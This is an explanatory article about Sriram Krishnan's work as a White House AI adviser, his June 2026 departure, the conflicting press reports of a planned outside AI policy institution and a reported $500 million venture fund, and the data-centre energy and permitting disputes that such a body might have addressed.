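# Sriram Krishnan's planned outside AI policy institution

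## Who is Sriram Krishnan, and what did he do in the White House?

Sriram Krishnan is an Indian-born American technology executive and investor who advised Donald Trump's White House on artificial intelligence (AI) from January 2025 to the end of June 2026. He announced his departure on 6 June 2026 in a post on X that also mentioned a plan to build "institutions". The news drew attention because Krishnan had helped write the administration's main AI policies and the Washington Post reported the same day that he planned to keep influencing policy through a new body outside government.

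### From Microsoft to the White House

Krishnan was born in Chennai in 1984 and studied engineering near the city. In 2007 he moved to the United States to work for Microsoft, where he was a founding member of Windows Azure, the company's cloud computing platform. He spent six years in Seattle, moved to Silicon Valley, held senior product jobs at Snap, Facebook, Yahoo and Twitter, and became a US citizen in 2016, according to American Kahani's *Sriram Krishnan Departs the White House* (2026).

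In 2021 he moved into investing as a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm often known as a16z. (A general partner runs a venture fund and invests other people's money.) The fullest account of his time there comes from a critic, the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that tracks officials' ties to industry. According to its profile of Krishnan in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), he worked first on social media investments and then, from 2023, ran the firm's new London office, which invested in blockchain and crypto companies. He left in November 2024, and the office closed soon afterwards. The firm's two founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, had each given $2.5 million that year to a political committee supporting Trump.

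Krishnan's short time at Twitter in 2022 probably mattered as much for his move to the White House. He was in a small group that helped Elon Musk there just after Musk bought the company. David Sacks, another investor in the group, later recruited him to the administration.

Trump announced the appointment on 22 December 2024, and it set off a fight within his own coalition. Krishnan had argued for lifting the per-country caps on employment-based green cards, which leave skilled Indian workers waiting for decades. Laura Loomer, a far-right activist close to Trump, called the choice "deeply disturbing", and others attacked Krishnan in openly racist terms. Much of the quarrel then moved to H-1B visas, the temporary work visas that technology companies use to hire foreign specialists, although Krishnan had not specifically commented on those. Sacks answered that Krishnan would advise on AI and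 have no say over immigration. Schwartz (2025) read the episode as an early sign of a split between Trump's Silicon Valley backers and his anti-immigration base in *An ugly debate over immigration reveals cracks in the fragile Trump coalition*, and noted that Trump seemed to side with the Silicon Valley backers. When Krishnan resigned eighteen months later, Brady (2026) recalled the dispute in the American Conservative article *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration*.

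### The job

Krishnan was senior policy adviser for AI at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In announcing the appointment, Trump said Krishnan would work closely with Sacks and help "shape and coordinate" AI policy across the government, as quoted in NTD's *Former Musk Adviser Sriram Krishnan Leaving White House AI Role* (2026).

Sacks was the senior of the two. Trump had made him "AI and crypto czar", an informal title for an adviser with a broad brief and no department, and had said he would "guide policy" in both fields (Fortune, 2024). Michael Kratsios, the head of the science office, also had a large share of the work. Krishnan therefore never had the final say, and his influence came from drafting, negotiation and access to the people who did. Trump still rated it highly, saying in December 2025, "Without him, things on AI would not function well."

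American Kahani reported that Krishnan moved in early 2026 to the National Economic Council, the White House body that coordinates economic policy. The move put AI closer to questions of regulation and market structure. It also put him alongside Ryan Baasch, a council official who worked with him and Sacks to win over Congress.

### The AI Action Plan

In his farewell post, Krishnan said the work he was proudest of included the AI Action Plan, the executive order on a national AI policy framework, the administration's "AI acceleration" partnerships and his advocacy of American AI technology abroad.

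The administration published the AI Action Plan, its overall AI strategy, on 23 July 2025. Krishnan said he had helped "architect" it. Its official authors were Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, in his role as national security adviser. *America's AI Action Plan*, an article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, described months of research and writing across the federal government.

The White House's summary of *America's AI Action Plan* divides it into three pillars: accelerating innovation, building infrastructure, and leading in international diplomacy and security. Explaining the plan at a Politico conference in September 2025, Krishnan said that the country should be able to build the data centres and power supply that AI needs, that American companies should have the resources to make the leading models, and that the rest of the world should run on American technology instead of Chinese.

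The plan is a long list of recommended actions for federal agencies, so it bound nobody outside government, and much of it needed further orders or rules. The full text, which AGORA reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), recommends exempting data centres from some environmental reviews, opening federal land to them and their power plants, and having utilities keep existing plants running longer. It also recommends that agencies consider a state's AI rules before awarding AI-related funding, and give less where those rules might make the funding less effective.

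The plan was also broader than its reputation suggests. It acknowledged that the inner workings of the most advanced models are "poorly understood", proposed a research programme on the problem, and called for the government to be at the forefront of testing such models for national security risks. The testing proposal got little attention in 2025, but by the following summer such testing had become the main focus of AI policy in Washington.

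### The order against state AI laws

Preemption means federal law overriding state law. The administration wanted it for AI because states had begun to pass their own AI laws while Congress had passed no general one, and companies complained about having to follow fifty sets of rules. Supporters of the state laws see them as the only protection available until Congress acts.

On 11 December 2025, with Krishnan beside him in the Oval Office, Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws. It appears in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An executive order instructs federal agencies and cannot by itself cancel a state statute, so this one used lawsuits and funding conditions to put pressure on states. Trump gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up a task force with the sole job of suing states over their AI laws. The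 Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of state AI laws it considered "onerous". States with laws on the list would lose access to part of the money left in a federal broadband programme, and other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.

Under the order, the Federal Communications Commission would also consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. The Federal Trade Commission would explain when a state law requiring a model to alter "truthful outputs" effectively requires deception, which federal law forbids. The order cited Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unfair treatment of protected groups by AI systems, as an example of a bad state law. The administration argued that a developer might have to make its model give false answers to comply.

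Finally, Trump told Sacks and Kratsios to draft a law for Congress. The draft was not to override state rules on child safety, most data centre matters or a state's own use of AI. These exceptions applied only to the proposed law, so the order did not stop the task force from suing over a child safety statute in the meantime.

Krishnan said afterwards that the order would protect companies from "onerous state laws".

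### The framework for Congress

The promised proposal came out on 20 March 2026 and carried the names of Kratsios and Sacks. *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (DHInsights, 2026) describes it as four pages long, with 27 recommendations. The Revolving Door Project says Krishnan helped draft it, while Reuters wrote more generally that he had been involved in the effort to create a national framework.

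The central section of the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is its last, on preemption. The White House asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development at all, arguing that development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy. States would also be unable to punish a developer when someone else used its model to break the law. They could still apply their general laws against fraud and their laws protecting consumers and children, even where AI was involved, and they would keep their zoning powers over data centre locations.

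So a state could prosecute a company for defrauding customers with a chatbot, but could not require the company to test the chatbot's underlying model before release. The White House left fairly open whether anyone else would require such testing. It told Congress to create no new AI regulator and to rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards. But it also wanted the security agencies to have enough technical skill to understand the most advanced models and plan for the dangers.

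The other sections offered something to groups that might otherwise oppose the bill. Parents would get controls over their children's accounts, and data centres would not raise households' electricity bills. The administration said it believed that training models on copyrighted work is legal, but asked Congress to leave the dispute to the courts.

### Exporting the American AI stack

"American AI stack" is the administration's term for US chips, cloud services, models and applications offered abroad as a package. The aim is both commercial and strategic, since a country that runs its hospitals and ministries on American systems will find it hard to switch to Chinese ones.

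Trump ordered an AI export programme on the day the AI Action Plan came out. Under the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), groups of companies propose packages to the Commerce Department. Each package must cover hardware and data storage, data pipelines, models, security measures and applications for particular uses such as health care or farming. It must also name the target countries and explain who will own and run the data centres. The packages the department picks get priority for federal support, including loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and insurance against political risk, but they are still subject to export controls.

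At a summit in India in February 2026, Kratsios added to the offer. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists a new fund at the World Bank, a branch of the Peace Corps for technical volunteers, and a plan to include partner countries' own AI companies in the packages.

Krishnan promoted this policy abroad. He went to the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the signing of a US–UK technology deal that September and the summit in India, where he urged the European Union to be "less focused on governance and less focused on doomerism". He also defended the sale of American AI chips to China, a position contested even among Republicans, because he said American companies needed the market share. The diplomacy had mixed results. By December 2025 the United States had paused its commitments under the British deal in a dispute over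 food standards, online safety rules and digital taxes.

### What had changed by June 2026

These policies were based on the belief that the main danger was falling behind China and that government helped most by staying out of the way. Krishnan liked to quote Sacks's phrase "let them cook" about the technology companies.

Mythos, a model built by the AI company Anthropic, made that harder to sustain. It was good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to frighten bank executives and intelligence agencies. The Information reported in July that such fears, together with public worry about jobs and electricity prices, had upended Trump's AI agenda. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) also warned of models that find unknown weaknesses and write working attacks with very little human help.

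The White House first responded by making deals with AI companies. In May, Krishnan helped broker an agreement under which Google, Microsoft and xAI would let the government examine their models before public release, according to The Next Web's *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (2026). An executive order followed on 2 June, four days before he announced he was leaving.

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary review. Officials would develop a classified test of how well a model can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer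 could also help the government choose those partners. The order counts the 30 days back from this early release to partners, although some press accounts counted them back from the public release. Under a separate clause, none of this could be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

Those 30 days were a compromise. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. In *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, Pompilio (2026) found the signed text otherwise nearly identical to the draft Politico published on 22 May.

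Trump's December order gave Sacks's office a role in all six sections that set out tasks. It also required consultation with the president's economic policy assistant, who heads the National Economic Council, on the lawsuits and the list of state laws. The June order mentions neither office. It put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for software flaws and divided the model reviews among the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency at Homeland Security, with the National Cyber Director, the president's adviser on cybersecurity, among those consulted. The difference partly reflects the June order's subject, since testing hacking tools is not an economic council's job, but the change of subject also moved the work away from Krishnan's part of the White House.

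Sacks's appointment, which was limited to 130 days of work, had already run out in March. He stayed on only as co-chair, with Kratsios, of the president's council of outside science advisers, whose members Fortune (2026) reported that month.

Later in June, Axios described who now held influence over AI policy in *Inside the White House's AI power center*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had gained influence because banks trusted him and because he had stressed the danger that Mythos posed to finance. He was at odds with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who thought the Treasury was overstepping, while Bessent's side thought Cairncross was too slow. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had just imposed export controls on Anthropic. Axios called the controls in effect a licensing regime, which the 2 June order had disclaimed. Baasch was left to continue Sacks and Krishnan's work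 inside the White House.

Krishnan gave no reason for leaving, according to a Reuters report that the South China Morning Post ran as *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026). Press coverage suggested a link between his exit and these events by placing them side by side. Reuters noted that he was leaving while Trump considered having the government take stakes in AI companies, which would be a sharp change from the hands-off approach. The clash over export controls cannot have caused his exit, since it came after he announced it. The loss of Sacks and the shift towards security came before the announcement and could have caused it, but no named source has said so. There is also some evidence against a falling-out: Krishnan was still negotiating with the companies in May, the White House praised him as he was leaving, and Sacks said he would stay on as an "outside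 adviser".

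## What did Krishnan say he would build, and what did the press report?

In June 2026 Krishnan briefly described his plans in a post on X but did not mention a policy institution. Unnamed people told the Washington Post and The Information, a subscription technology news site, that he planned to build one. Other outlets then combined these reports with his post, and some wrongly reported that Krishnan himself had announced an institute.

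### Krishnan's post

In his post on Saturday 6 June, Krishnan wrote that he would take a break and then work on "some of the large challenges facing America on AI". Bloomberg's *Top White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan to step down from post* (2026) includes the parenthesis that followed, "more on that later", which several other outlets cut.

The Indian news agency IANS quoted the post at greater length in *Indian-American AI adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave White House*. Krishnan gave three examples of the "tough issues" ahead: energy, data centres and "a clear path for Americans to experience the benefits of AI". He planned on "building institutions" to deal with some of these problems for the United States and allied countries.

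Krishnan did not call any of this a think tank (an organisation that produces policy research and proposals, usually a nonprofit), give a name, or mention funders or staff. "Institutions" could mean a research group, a training programme, a company that builds power plants or an investment fund, and the plural leaves it unclear whether he had one project in mind or several. The mention of allies may be a small clue, since much of his White House work had been promoting American AI technology abroad, but almost any of these bodies could work with allied countries.

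### What the unnamed sources described

The press had the story before Krishnan posted. Reuters' first report, *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position, the Information reports* (Shah, 2026), was online by 12:40 p.m. that Saturday. It relied entirely on The Information and mentioned no statement from Krishnan. The Washington Post published its own story hours before Krishnan posted, according to American Kahani. So accounts of a policy body were already circulating when he wrote, and he neither confirmed nor denied them. He may not have been ready to give details.

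Cat Zakrzewski of the Washington Post reported in *Top Trump AI/Data Center adviser to leave the White House* (2026) that Krishnan had told administration officials he was leaving "to start an outside institution that will influence technology policy", citing one person familiar with his plans. According to American Kahani, that person spoke on condition of anonymity, and the Post also reported that Krishnan was expected to keep an active role in the administration's approach to AI. If the source was right, Krishnan had told colleagues in government that the institution was his reason for leaving, so the idea had gone beyond private talk among friends.

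The Information described the institution more specifically but was less definite about whether Krishnan would start it. According to Shah's summary, he "has discussed starting" a policy institution, staffed with engineers, to support the Trump administration's AI plans. Shah added that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. News agencies routinely say this when they relay another outlet's scoop, so it is no particular reason to doubt the story, but it does mean that Reuters did not independently confirm it.

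The two accounts are compatible but differ in certainty and purpose. Someone who has discussed starting an institution may not have decided to do it, whereas the Post's source described a settled intention. An organisation that tries to influence technology policy may press the government to change course, while one that supports the administration's plans would help it reach goals it has already chosen. Only The Information mentioned engineers, which suggests technical work alongside the usual papers and lobbying, although Shah's short summary does not explain what the engineers would have done.

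Both reports are worth taking seriously. They correctly said that Krishnan was leaving and when, which he confirmed within hours, so their sources evidently knew something of his affairs. They also agree on the central point, a policy body outside government. But the same person could have spoken to both outlets, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. A source can also be right about a departure date and wrong about what comes next, since plans for a new organisation often change.

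Dan Primack of Axios was vaguer, expecting "some sort of AI consulting shop" without knowing who would fund it. A consulting firm sells advice to clients, unlike a think tank, which usually relies on donations. Primack's phrase is best read as an informed guess, but it shows that a well-connected business reporter could not tell in June what kind of organisation this would be. In its 18 June rundown of the people with power over AI policy, Axios mentioned Krishnan's coming exit but not his next project.

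Some of the larger news agencies also left out the institution. Reuters had an on-the-record statement once Krishnan posted. *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (Reuters, 2026) quotes his aim of tackling AI challenges but does not mention a policy institution. Bloomberg credited The Information and the Post with the news of his departure but did not repeat what they had reported about his plans. These omissions don't show that the reports were wrong, since an agency with a named source has less need of an anonymous one.

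The closest thing to an official acknowledgement came from Kush Desai, a White House spokesman. Wexler (2026), in *Sriram Krishnan is leaving the White House AI job*, cites a Washington Post report that quotes Desai as looking forward to working with Krishnan "in his new venture". Desai evidently expected Krishnan to start something, but "venture" could mean a nonprofit or a business. The word fits the venture fund that The Information reported in October at least as well as it fits a policy institution.

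### Who called him an "outside adviser"?

David Sacks replied to Krishnan's announcement in a public post the same day, calling the departure "a huge loss for the administration". According to IANS, he added that he was glad "we'll continue working together with you as an outside adviser".

By "we", Sacks could have meant the White House, the president's council of science advisers or the people who had worked on AI policy with him. Bloomberg and IANS still described him as the White House's AI and crypto adviser, but by then he only co-chaired the council. Bloomberg took "we" to mean the White House and attributed the statement to him.

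Some later reports did not attribute the statement about an advisory role to Sacks. The Next Web wrote that Krishnan himself had said he planned to keep working with the White House as an outside adviser. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishan Departs* cites Bloomberg for the claim that he "plans to remain on as an adviser". That wording omits both Sacks as the source and the word "outside", so a reader might think Krishnan was keeping a government post. The press quoted nothing about an advisory role from Krishnan's own post. The Revolving Door Project, which is hostile to both men, still credited the statement to Sacks in its profile of 31 August.

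A promise from Krishnan would have been a commitment about his own future, whereas Sacks was saying a warm public goodbye to a colleague. Sacks did not specify the adviser's title, duties or term, which would partly determine the legal position. Still, the Post also reported a continuing active role, so Sacks was probably describing a real expectation.

The table sets out the June accounts with the evidence behind each.

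| Account | What Krishnan would do next | Basis | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnan's post | Take a break, then build "institutions" for America and its allies | His own words | What kind, how many, who would pay and who would work there |
| Washington Post (Zakrzewski) | Start an outside institution to influence technology policy | One unnamed person familiar with his plans | Which policies, what legal form, whose money |
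| The Information, through Reuters (Shah) | Perhaps start a policy institution with engineers on its staff to support the administration's AI plans | Unnamed people familiar with the matter | Whether he had decided, and what the engineers would do |
| Dan Primack of Axios | Open "some sort of AI consulting shop" | Primack's own expectation | Who would fund it |
| David Sacks | Go on working with Sacks and others as an "outside adviser" | Sacks's public reply | Duties, and any link to a new institution |

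### How a discussion became an "independent" institute

Some articles hedged the plan in one place and stated it as fact in another. The Next Web wrote in the body of its story that Krishnan was "reportedly starting a new institution", but the summary at the top dropped "reportedly". In the last sentence, the writer asked what "Krishnan's new institution" would do for his old firm, Andreessen Horowitz.

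Wexler attributed the plan to Krishnan himself. She wrote that the institution would keep influencing technology policy "by his own description", but the description came from the anonymous source. A list of questions and answers below the article also states that Krishnan "says he plans to start an outside institution" to work on AI policy challenges facing the US and its allies. That sentence reads as if he had announced the plan, because it combines the outside institution, which comes from the Washington Post's source, with the mention of allies, which comes from Krishnan's post.

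The website Everhem combined three accounts. Its article *Why Sriram Krishnan Leaving the White House Matters for the AI Race* (2026) reports that Krishnan "stated" that he would launch an outside organisation to recruit engineers who would help the government with energy, infrastructure and policy. The detail about engineers comes from The Information, the word "outside" from the Post and the energy problem from Krishnan. Everhem also called the organisation a "new, independent tech institute". Techyon used "independent" in the headline of *Sriram Krishnan Exits White House AI Role to Launch Independent Policy Institution*, an article labelled as generated by software from technical news.

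These are minor sites and weak evidence of what Krishnan intended. They matter mainly because they could easily mislead a reader who searched for the story into thinking that he had announced an independent institute.

More careful writers made clear that his plans were uncertain. On 15 June, nine days after the announcement, Mullick (2026) wrote in *Sriram Krishnan's next move fuels AI speculation* that Krishnan had yet to disclose his plans and that, according to some reports, he was "exploring" an outside institution. Mullick listed a return to venture investing and a leading role in the AI sector as other possibilities.

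"Independent" is the least justified of the added words. Zakrzewski wrote "outside", which means only that the institution would not be part of the government. "Independent" makes the stronger claim that it could reach and publish conclusions its patrons dislike. A lobbying firm, for example, is outside government, but its advice is not independent of its clients.

If The Information's sources were right about its purpose, the planned institution would have existed to support one administration's AI plans. The White House had already asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development. Supporting those plans would have committed the institution, before its engineers started work, to opposing state laws that make companies test their models before release.

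An institute that is free to choose its methods but not its goals has a good deal less freedom than "independent institute" suggests. Plenty of serious think tanks have a political outlook, though, and people who share a government's aims are sometimes its most useful critics. Engineers who wanted the administration's export programme to succeed might be the first to notice that a package of chips and software did not work for the country buying it. Krishnan had also helped write the plans he would be supporting, so he would have been promoting his own views.

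It was also unclear which plans the institution would support. By mid-June the administration had moved from the hands-off approach of its 2025 AI Action Plan towards voluntary security reviews and export controls. An institution that backed each change would have been close to an arm of the administration, while one that kept to the 2025 plan might soon have been arguing against the government it was supposed to help. The Post described the institution more broadly, as one that would influence technology policy. That leaves more room for the second course, but the Post's source did not say whether Krishnan would have taken it.

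## What became of the plan after he left?

By 5 December 2026, five months after Krishnan left the White House, no outlet had reported the launch of a policy institution he led. A web search that day found no name, website, staff or filing for one. In October, The Information reported that he was trying to raise about $500 million for a venture fund to invest in AI companies.

### July to December

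Krishnan had said he would take a break, so his silence in July means little. On 31 August the Revolving Door Project published a profile of him that included nothing about his plans except Sacks's "outside adviser" remark. The profile was part of a series on "AI villains" and was unlikely to omit a new pressure group of his, so probably nothing was public by then.

The report about the fund came out by 8 October. Over the next eight weeks, no outlet reported that the fund had launched, taken its first commitments or bought a stake in a company. No outlet reported that Krishnan had dropped the institution either.

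### The reported fund

The Information's *Ex-Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishnan Targets Raising a $500 Million Venture Fund* relies mainly on three people familiar with the matter. They described an AI-focused fund that aims to raise around $500 million and invest in growth-stage and later-stage companies. Growth-stage companies already have customers and need money to expand, while later-stage companies may be close to a sale or a stock market listing.

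The finer detail comes from *特朗普前AI顾问斯里拉姆・克里希南拟募集5亿美元AI风投基金* (2026), a long Chinese article that the financial site 金融界 posted on 8 October. It is evidently a translation or close paraphrase of The Information's article, since its opening matches that outlet's summary almost sentence for sentence and it refers to the outlet's earlier reporting.

The Chinese text says Krishnan led the drafting of the AI Action Plan, whereas he claimed only to have helped. It also says his exit "stemmed from" the trouble that Mythos caused for the administration's light approach to regulation. That would be the first explanation of why he left, but the text cites no source for it, and a translator could easily have turned two events that happened together into cause and effect.

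The number of people who supplied each detail varies a good deal. The first row of the table appears in both The Information's own summary and the Chinese version, but the other rows rely on the Chinese version alone.

| Detail | Unnamed people behind it |
|---|---|
| An AI-focused fund of about $500 million for growth-stage and later-stage companies | Three |
| Krishnan had thought about starting his own fund before he joined the government | Three |
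| The fund was still in preparation, with no date for a launch or a first close | Two |
| Possible investors include university endowments and other institutions | Two |
| Krishnan would be the sole general partner | One |
| The fund hoped to start investing before the end of 2026 | One |
| It would probably hire people with experience of both public policy and Silicon Valley | One |
| It would back American companies, preferably in national security and cybersecurity, and look for ones suited to public-private partnership | No number given |

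As sole general partner, Krishnan would choose the investments himself. The limited partners, who supply a fund's money, would be relying on one person, with no colleague to take over if he went back into government.

The $500 million target is high for a first fund. His wife, Aarthi Ramamurthy, is also a sole general partner, and Fortune (2025) reported that her firm, Schema Ventures, started with $20 million. But Krishnan's fund would be small next to many of its rivals, since investors in mature companies write large cheques. Spread over twenty companies, $500 million comes to $25 million each before fees, and the leading AI developers raise billions at a time. Limited partners could add to the fund's investments by putting extra money straight into the same companies, which is known as co-investment. It was unclear in October whether Krishnan would offer that.

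Later-stage investing would also be a change for him. His crypto work in London centred on early-stage companies, according to Axios' *What to know about Sriram Krishnan, whose AI appointment sparked MAGA outrage* (2024). The main exception was Andreessen Horowitz's $400 million investment in Musk's purchase of Twitter, a deal Krishnan worked on.

The model for the partnerships is aerospace, where NASA has paid private firms to develop rockets and capsules and then bought flights on them, while the firms stayed free to sell to other customers. An AI equivalent might be a company that finds software flaws for a federal agency and sells the same service to banks. The administration had moved towards this kind of security work by June, so the fund would be investing in an area that was getting federal attention and perhaps federal money. That creates a conflict of interest for anyone who also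 advises the government.

One person who had joined the fundraising talks and was interested in investing told The Information that Krishnan's mix of operating, investing and policy experience would help companies deal with complicated regulation. The same person said that many institutional investors had asked to hear about him and the fund. This is weak evidence of demand, because the source was already inclined to invest and investors can ask about a fund without committing money to it.

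In early October, no date had been set for a first close, the point at which the first investors sign binding commitments and after which the manager can start drawing on their money. The fund meant to invest by 31 December, less than three months away. Managers sometimes buy a stake with other money and transfer it to the fund later, so a deal before the first close was possible. But the year-end target came from one person and seems more like a hope than a schedule.

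### Did the fund replace the institution?

The simplest explanation is that Krishnan went back to an older plan that his White House job had interrupted. He had considered a fund before he went into government, and according to Axios, he announced that he was leaving Andreessen Horowitz before Trump offered him a job.

The fund, with three people behind it, is also better sourced than the institution was in June. 金融界's long account goes into his career, his citizenship and the attacks on his appointment, yet it has nothing about the planned institution. That is a telling gap, since The Information had broken the institution story itself and its reporters had good reason to return to it. (A translator may have cut the passage, of course.)

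Investors in a fund with one general partner usually want a contractual promise that he will spend most of his working time on it. Krishnan could still found a policy body, lend it his name or sit on its board, but he would struggle to run one day to day while raising and investing a first fund.

He may still intend to have both the fund and the institution. Nobody has reported that he gave up the institution, and five months, including a break, is a short time to set up a nonprofit. The fund would also do little about most of the problems he named in his farewell post, so he needs something else if he still wants to work on them. Energy and data centres depend heavily on permits, power grids and local consent, and a preference for security companies does not obviously bring ordinary Americans "the benefits of AI".

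The report that the fund would probably hire people with policy experience is weak evidence for this. Such staff could work for both organisations, but a fund that backs companies selling to the government needs people who understand procurement and regulation whether or not a separate institution ever opens. Investment firms also do policy work in their own name. Andreessen Horowitz spent $100,000 in 2024 on lobbying Congress about technology, blockchain, crypto and energy, according to the Revolving Door Project. The fund also wants people who know policy to work on investments, whereas the institution described in June was going to employ engineers to work on policy.

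It is also possible that the fund is one of the "institutions" Krishnan wrote about. People in finance call a lasting investment firm an institution, and the fund's reported aim of strengthening America's lead in technology is close to what he spent eighteen months promoting.

This reading fits Krishnan's own words but fits the unnamed sources' accounts badly. It would be odd to call a fund a policy institution. His post also mentioned allied countries, while the fund would reportedly favour American companies. The Chinese text calls his investment firm a "new 机构", which can be translated as "institution", but the word is the ordinary term for almost any organisation, so it doesn't show what he meant in June.

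The last two explanations are compatible, because Krishnan could count the fund as one of his institutions and still open a policy body later. Evidence up to early December suggests that the fund had become his main project and that the policy institution was at best postponed. The case that the fund replaced the institution entirely is weaker, because it relies mostly on a lack of news about the institution.

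### Which public records would show a launch?

Form D is the record to look for on the fund. A private fund files this short notice with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, to report that it is using an exemption to sell stakes to investors without registering them as a public company would. The form is due within 15 days of the first sale, which is the date the first investor is irrevocably committed.

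The form gives the fund's legal name, the people in charge, the amount offered and the amount sold. Journalists watch for these notices, and in January 2025 Fortune (2025) learned from an SEC filing that Reciprocal Ventures, a New York firm, was seeking $100 million for its third fund. Krishnan's fund could have any name, so searching for his name among the people in charge is more likely to find it. If no form had appeared by early December, that would not contradict the October report, because a fund may have nothing to file before its first close.

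Form D does not list the investors. If a public university's endowment put money in, a records request might reveal it. Fortune (2023) used public filings and such a request to show that the University of Michigan's endowment had invested in a fund run by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Public records laws generally do not cover private universities.

A policy institution would leave different traces, and they would appear more slowly. It would probably begin by incorporating in a state or in Washington, D.C., but the first papers often name only an agent and the person who filed them. Its next filings would depend on its tax status. A 501(c)(3), a nonprofit that can take tax-deductible gifts but may lobby only a little, normally applies to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for recognition. If it applies within 27 months of its formation, it can still have the status backdated, and the application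 becomes public only once the IRS approves it. A 501(c)(4), which may lobby freely but cannot offer donors a deduction, must notify the IRS within 60 days of its formation but does not have to apply for recognition.

Most nonprofits, apart from very small ones, then file a public yearly return, Form 990. It shows income, spending, the names of directors and the pay of senior staff, so it would reveal whether an institution employed engineers or had only a name and a bank account. An institution that opened in autumn 2026 and used calendar-year accounts would not owe its first return until mid-May 2027, and could get a six-month extension on request. A project that started inside an existing nonprofit might not file its own return.

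Lobbying registrations can appear sooner. An organisation whose own staff lobby Congress or senior officials generally has 45 days to register, and must name its lobbyists and the issues they work on. The rules exempt anyone who spends less than a fifth of their working time on lobbying, and organisations that spend less than about $16,000 on it in a quarter. A think tank that published papers and held briefings might never have to register.

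Ordinary web searches often miss entries in these registers, which have their own search tools. The lack of press reports is therefore better evidence that the institution had not launched publicly than the lack of a filing is. A group set up to influence policy would also want attention eventually, and would probably announce itself well before its first tax return was due.

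## What problems was the institution meant to work on?

Krishnan never published a work programme for the planned institution, so any link between its aims and particular tasks is inference. His farewell post listed some problems: energy, data centres, "a clear path" to the benefits of AI, and help for allied countries. The Information's sources added that engineers would support the administration's AI plans, which presumably would have included preemption, the White House's main request to Congress on AI.

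### Energy and data centres

American data centres used about 183 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, according to Pew Research figures in the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers*. Pew projects that this will rise 133% by 2030, to roughly 426 terawatt-hours. A site that draws 100 megawatts around the clock uses about as much electricity as 80,000 homes, and developers now plan sites several times that size.

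A developer needs suitably zoned land, building permits, usually a state air permit for backup generators, and a power supply. Where zoning allows data centres "by right", officials have to approve any project that meets the written standards. Many counties have now withdrawn that right. Tech Policy Press' *The State of Data Center Policy in the United States* lists Loudoun and Fairfax counties in Virginia among those that require a special permit instead, with site assessments, noise studies and public hearings. A few towns have effectively banned data centres by removing them from the list of permitted uses.

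Getting power often takes longer than getting permits. The utility studies whether its lines and plants can handle the new load, and the developer then waits for any upgrades needed. Some developers shorten the wait by generating power on site. The White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026) asked Congress to speed up federal permits for these on-site plants.

The fight over household bills comes from how utilities pay for upgrades. A regulated utility recovers the cost of new equipment from its customers over decades, through rates that a state commission approves. If a data centre pays too small a share, or closes early, other customers make up the difference. The White House wants Congress to protect households from this, but several states have already acted. *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*, a guide for developers from the law firm McGuireWoods,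 lists new ratepayer protection laws in Florida, Tennessee, Oklahoma and New Jersey. Pennsylvania now requires developers to pay for their own energy infrastructure and get local consent before they can receive state permits.

Other places have temporarily stopped issuing permits. On 14 July 2026 New York became the first state to impose a moratorium, pausing permits for data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more for up to a year. Texas halted new data centre connections to its grid pending an audit. Aton (2026) reported in *Coming to a county near you* that most governors and state legislators were reluctant to copy New York. By August, however, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. In *California cities pull the plug on data centers*, Ortiz (2026) counted at least 26 local measures passed or proposed in the state since June.

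National totals depend on the definition. KGTV's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) covers moratoriums and bans. Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* uses a count of more than 530 local laws, including those that only restrict data centres. In the same month, McGuireWoods put the number of local governments with bans or restrictions at "more than 100". There seems to be no agreed list, and compiling one would be a useful first job for a policy team.

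Local leaders worry about electricity and water bills, their neighbourhoods and the environment, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). Many also want time to write rules, and Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes governments that pause data center construction for this reason before any developer has applied.

The pauses may have caused less delay than one would expect from their number. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, checked the affected projects one by one and found that only three were likely to be late, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Those three account for about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned in moratorium areas. Most moratoriums didn't cover the project's site, didn't affect its permit or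 didn't overlap with its timeline. For example, a pause doesn't affect a project that already has its permit.

McGuireWoods gives a more alarming estimate of $64 billion in blocked or delayed projects. The two figures are hard to compare, since one is in dollars and the other in power, and SemiAnalysis left out a pause in Texas. An audit of known projects also misses those that developers never proposed because they expected opposition. But if SemiAnalysis is roughly right, moratoriums were not yet slowing construction much, and an institution set up to remove them would have added little capacity in the short run.

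### What would engineers add?

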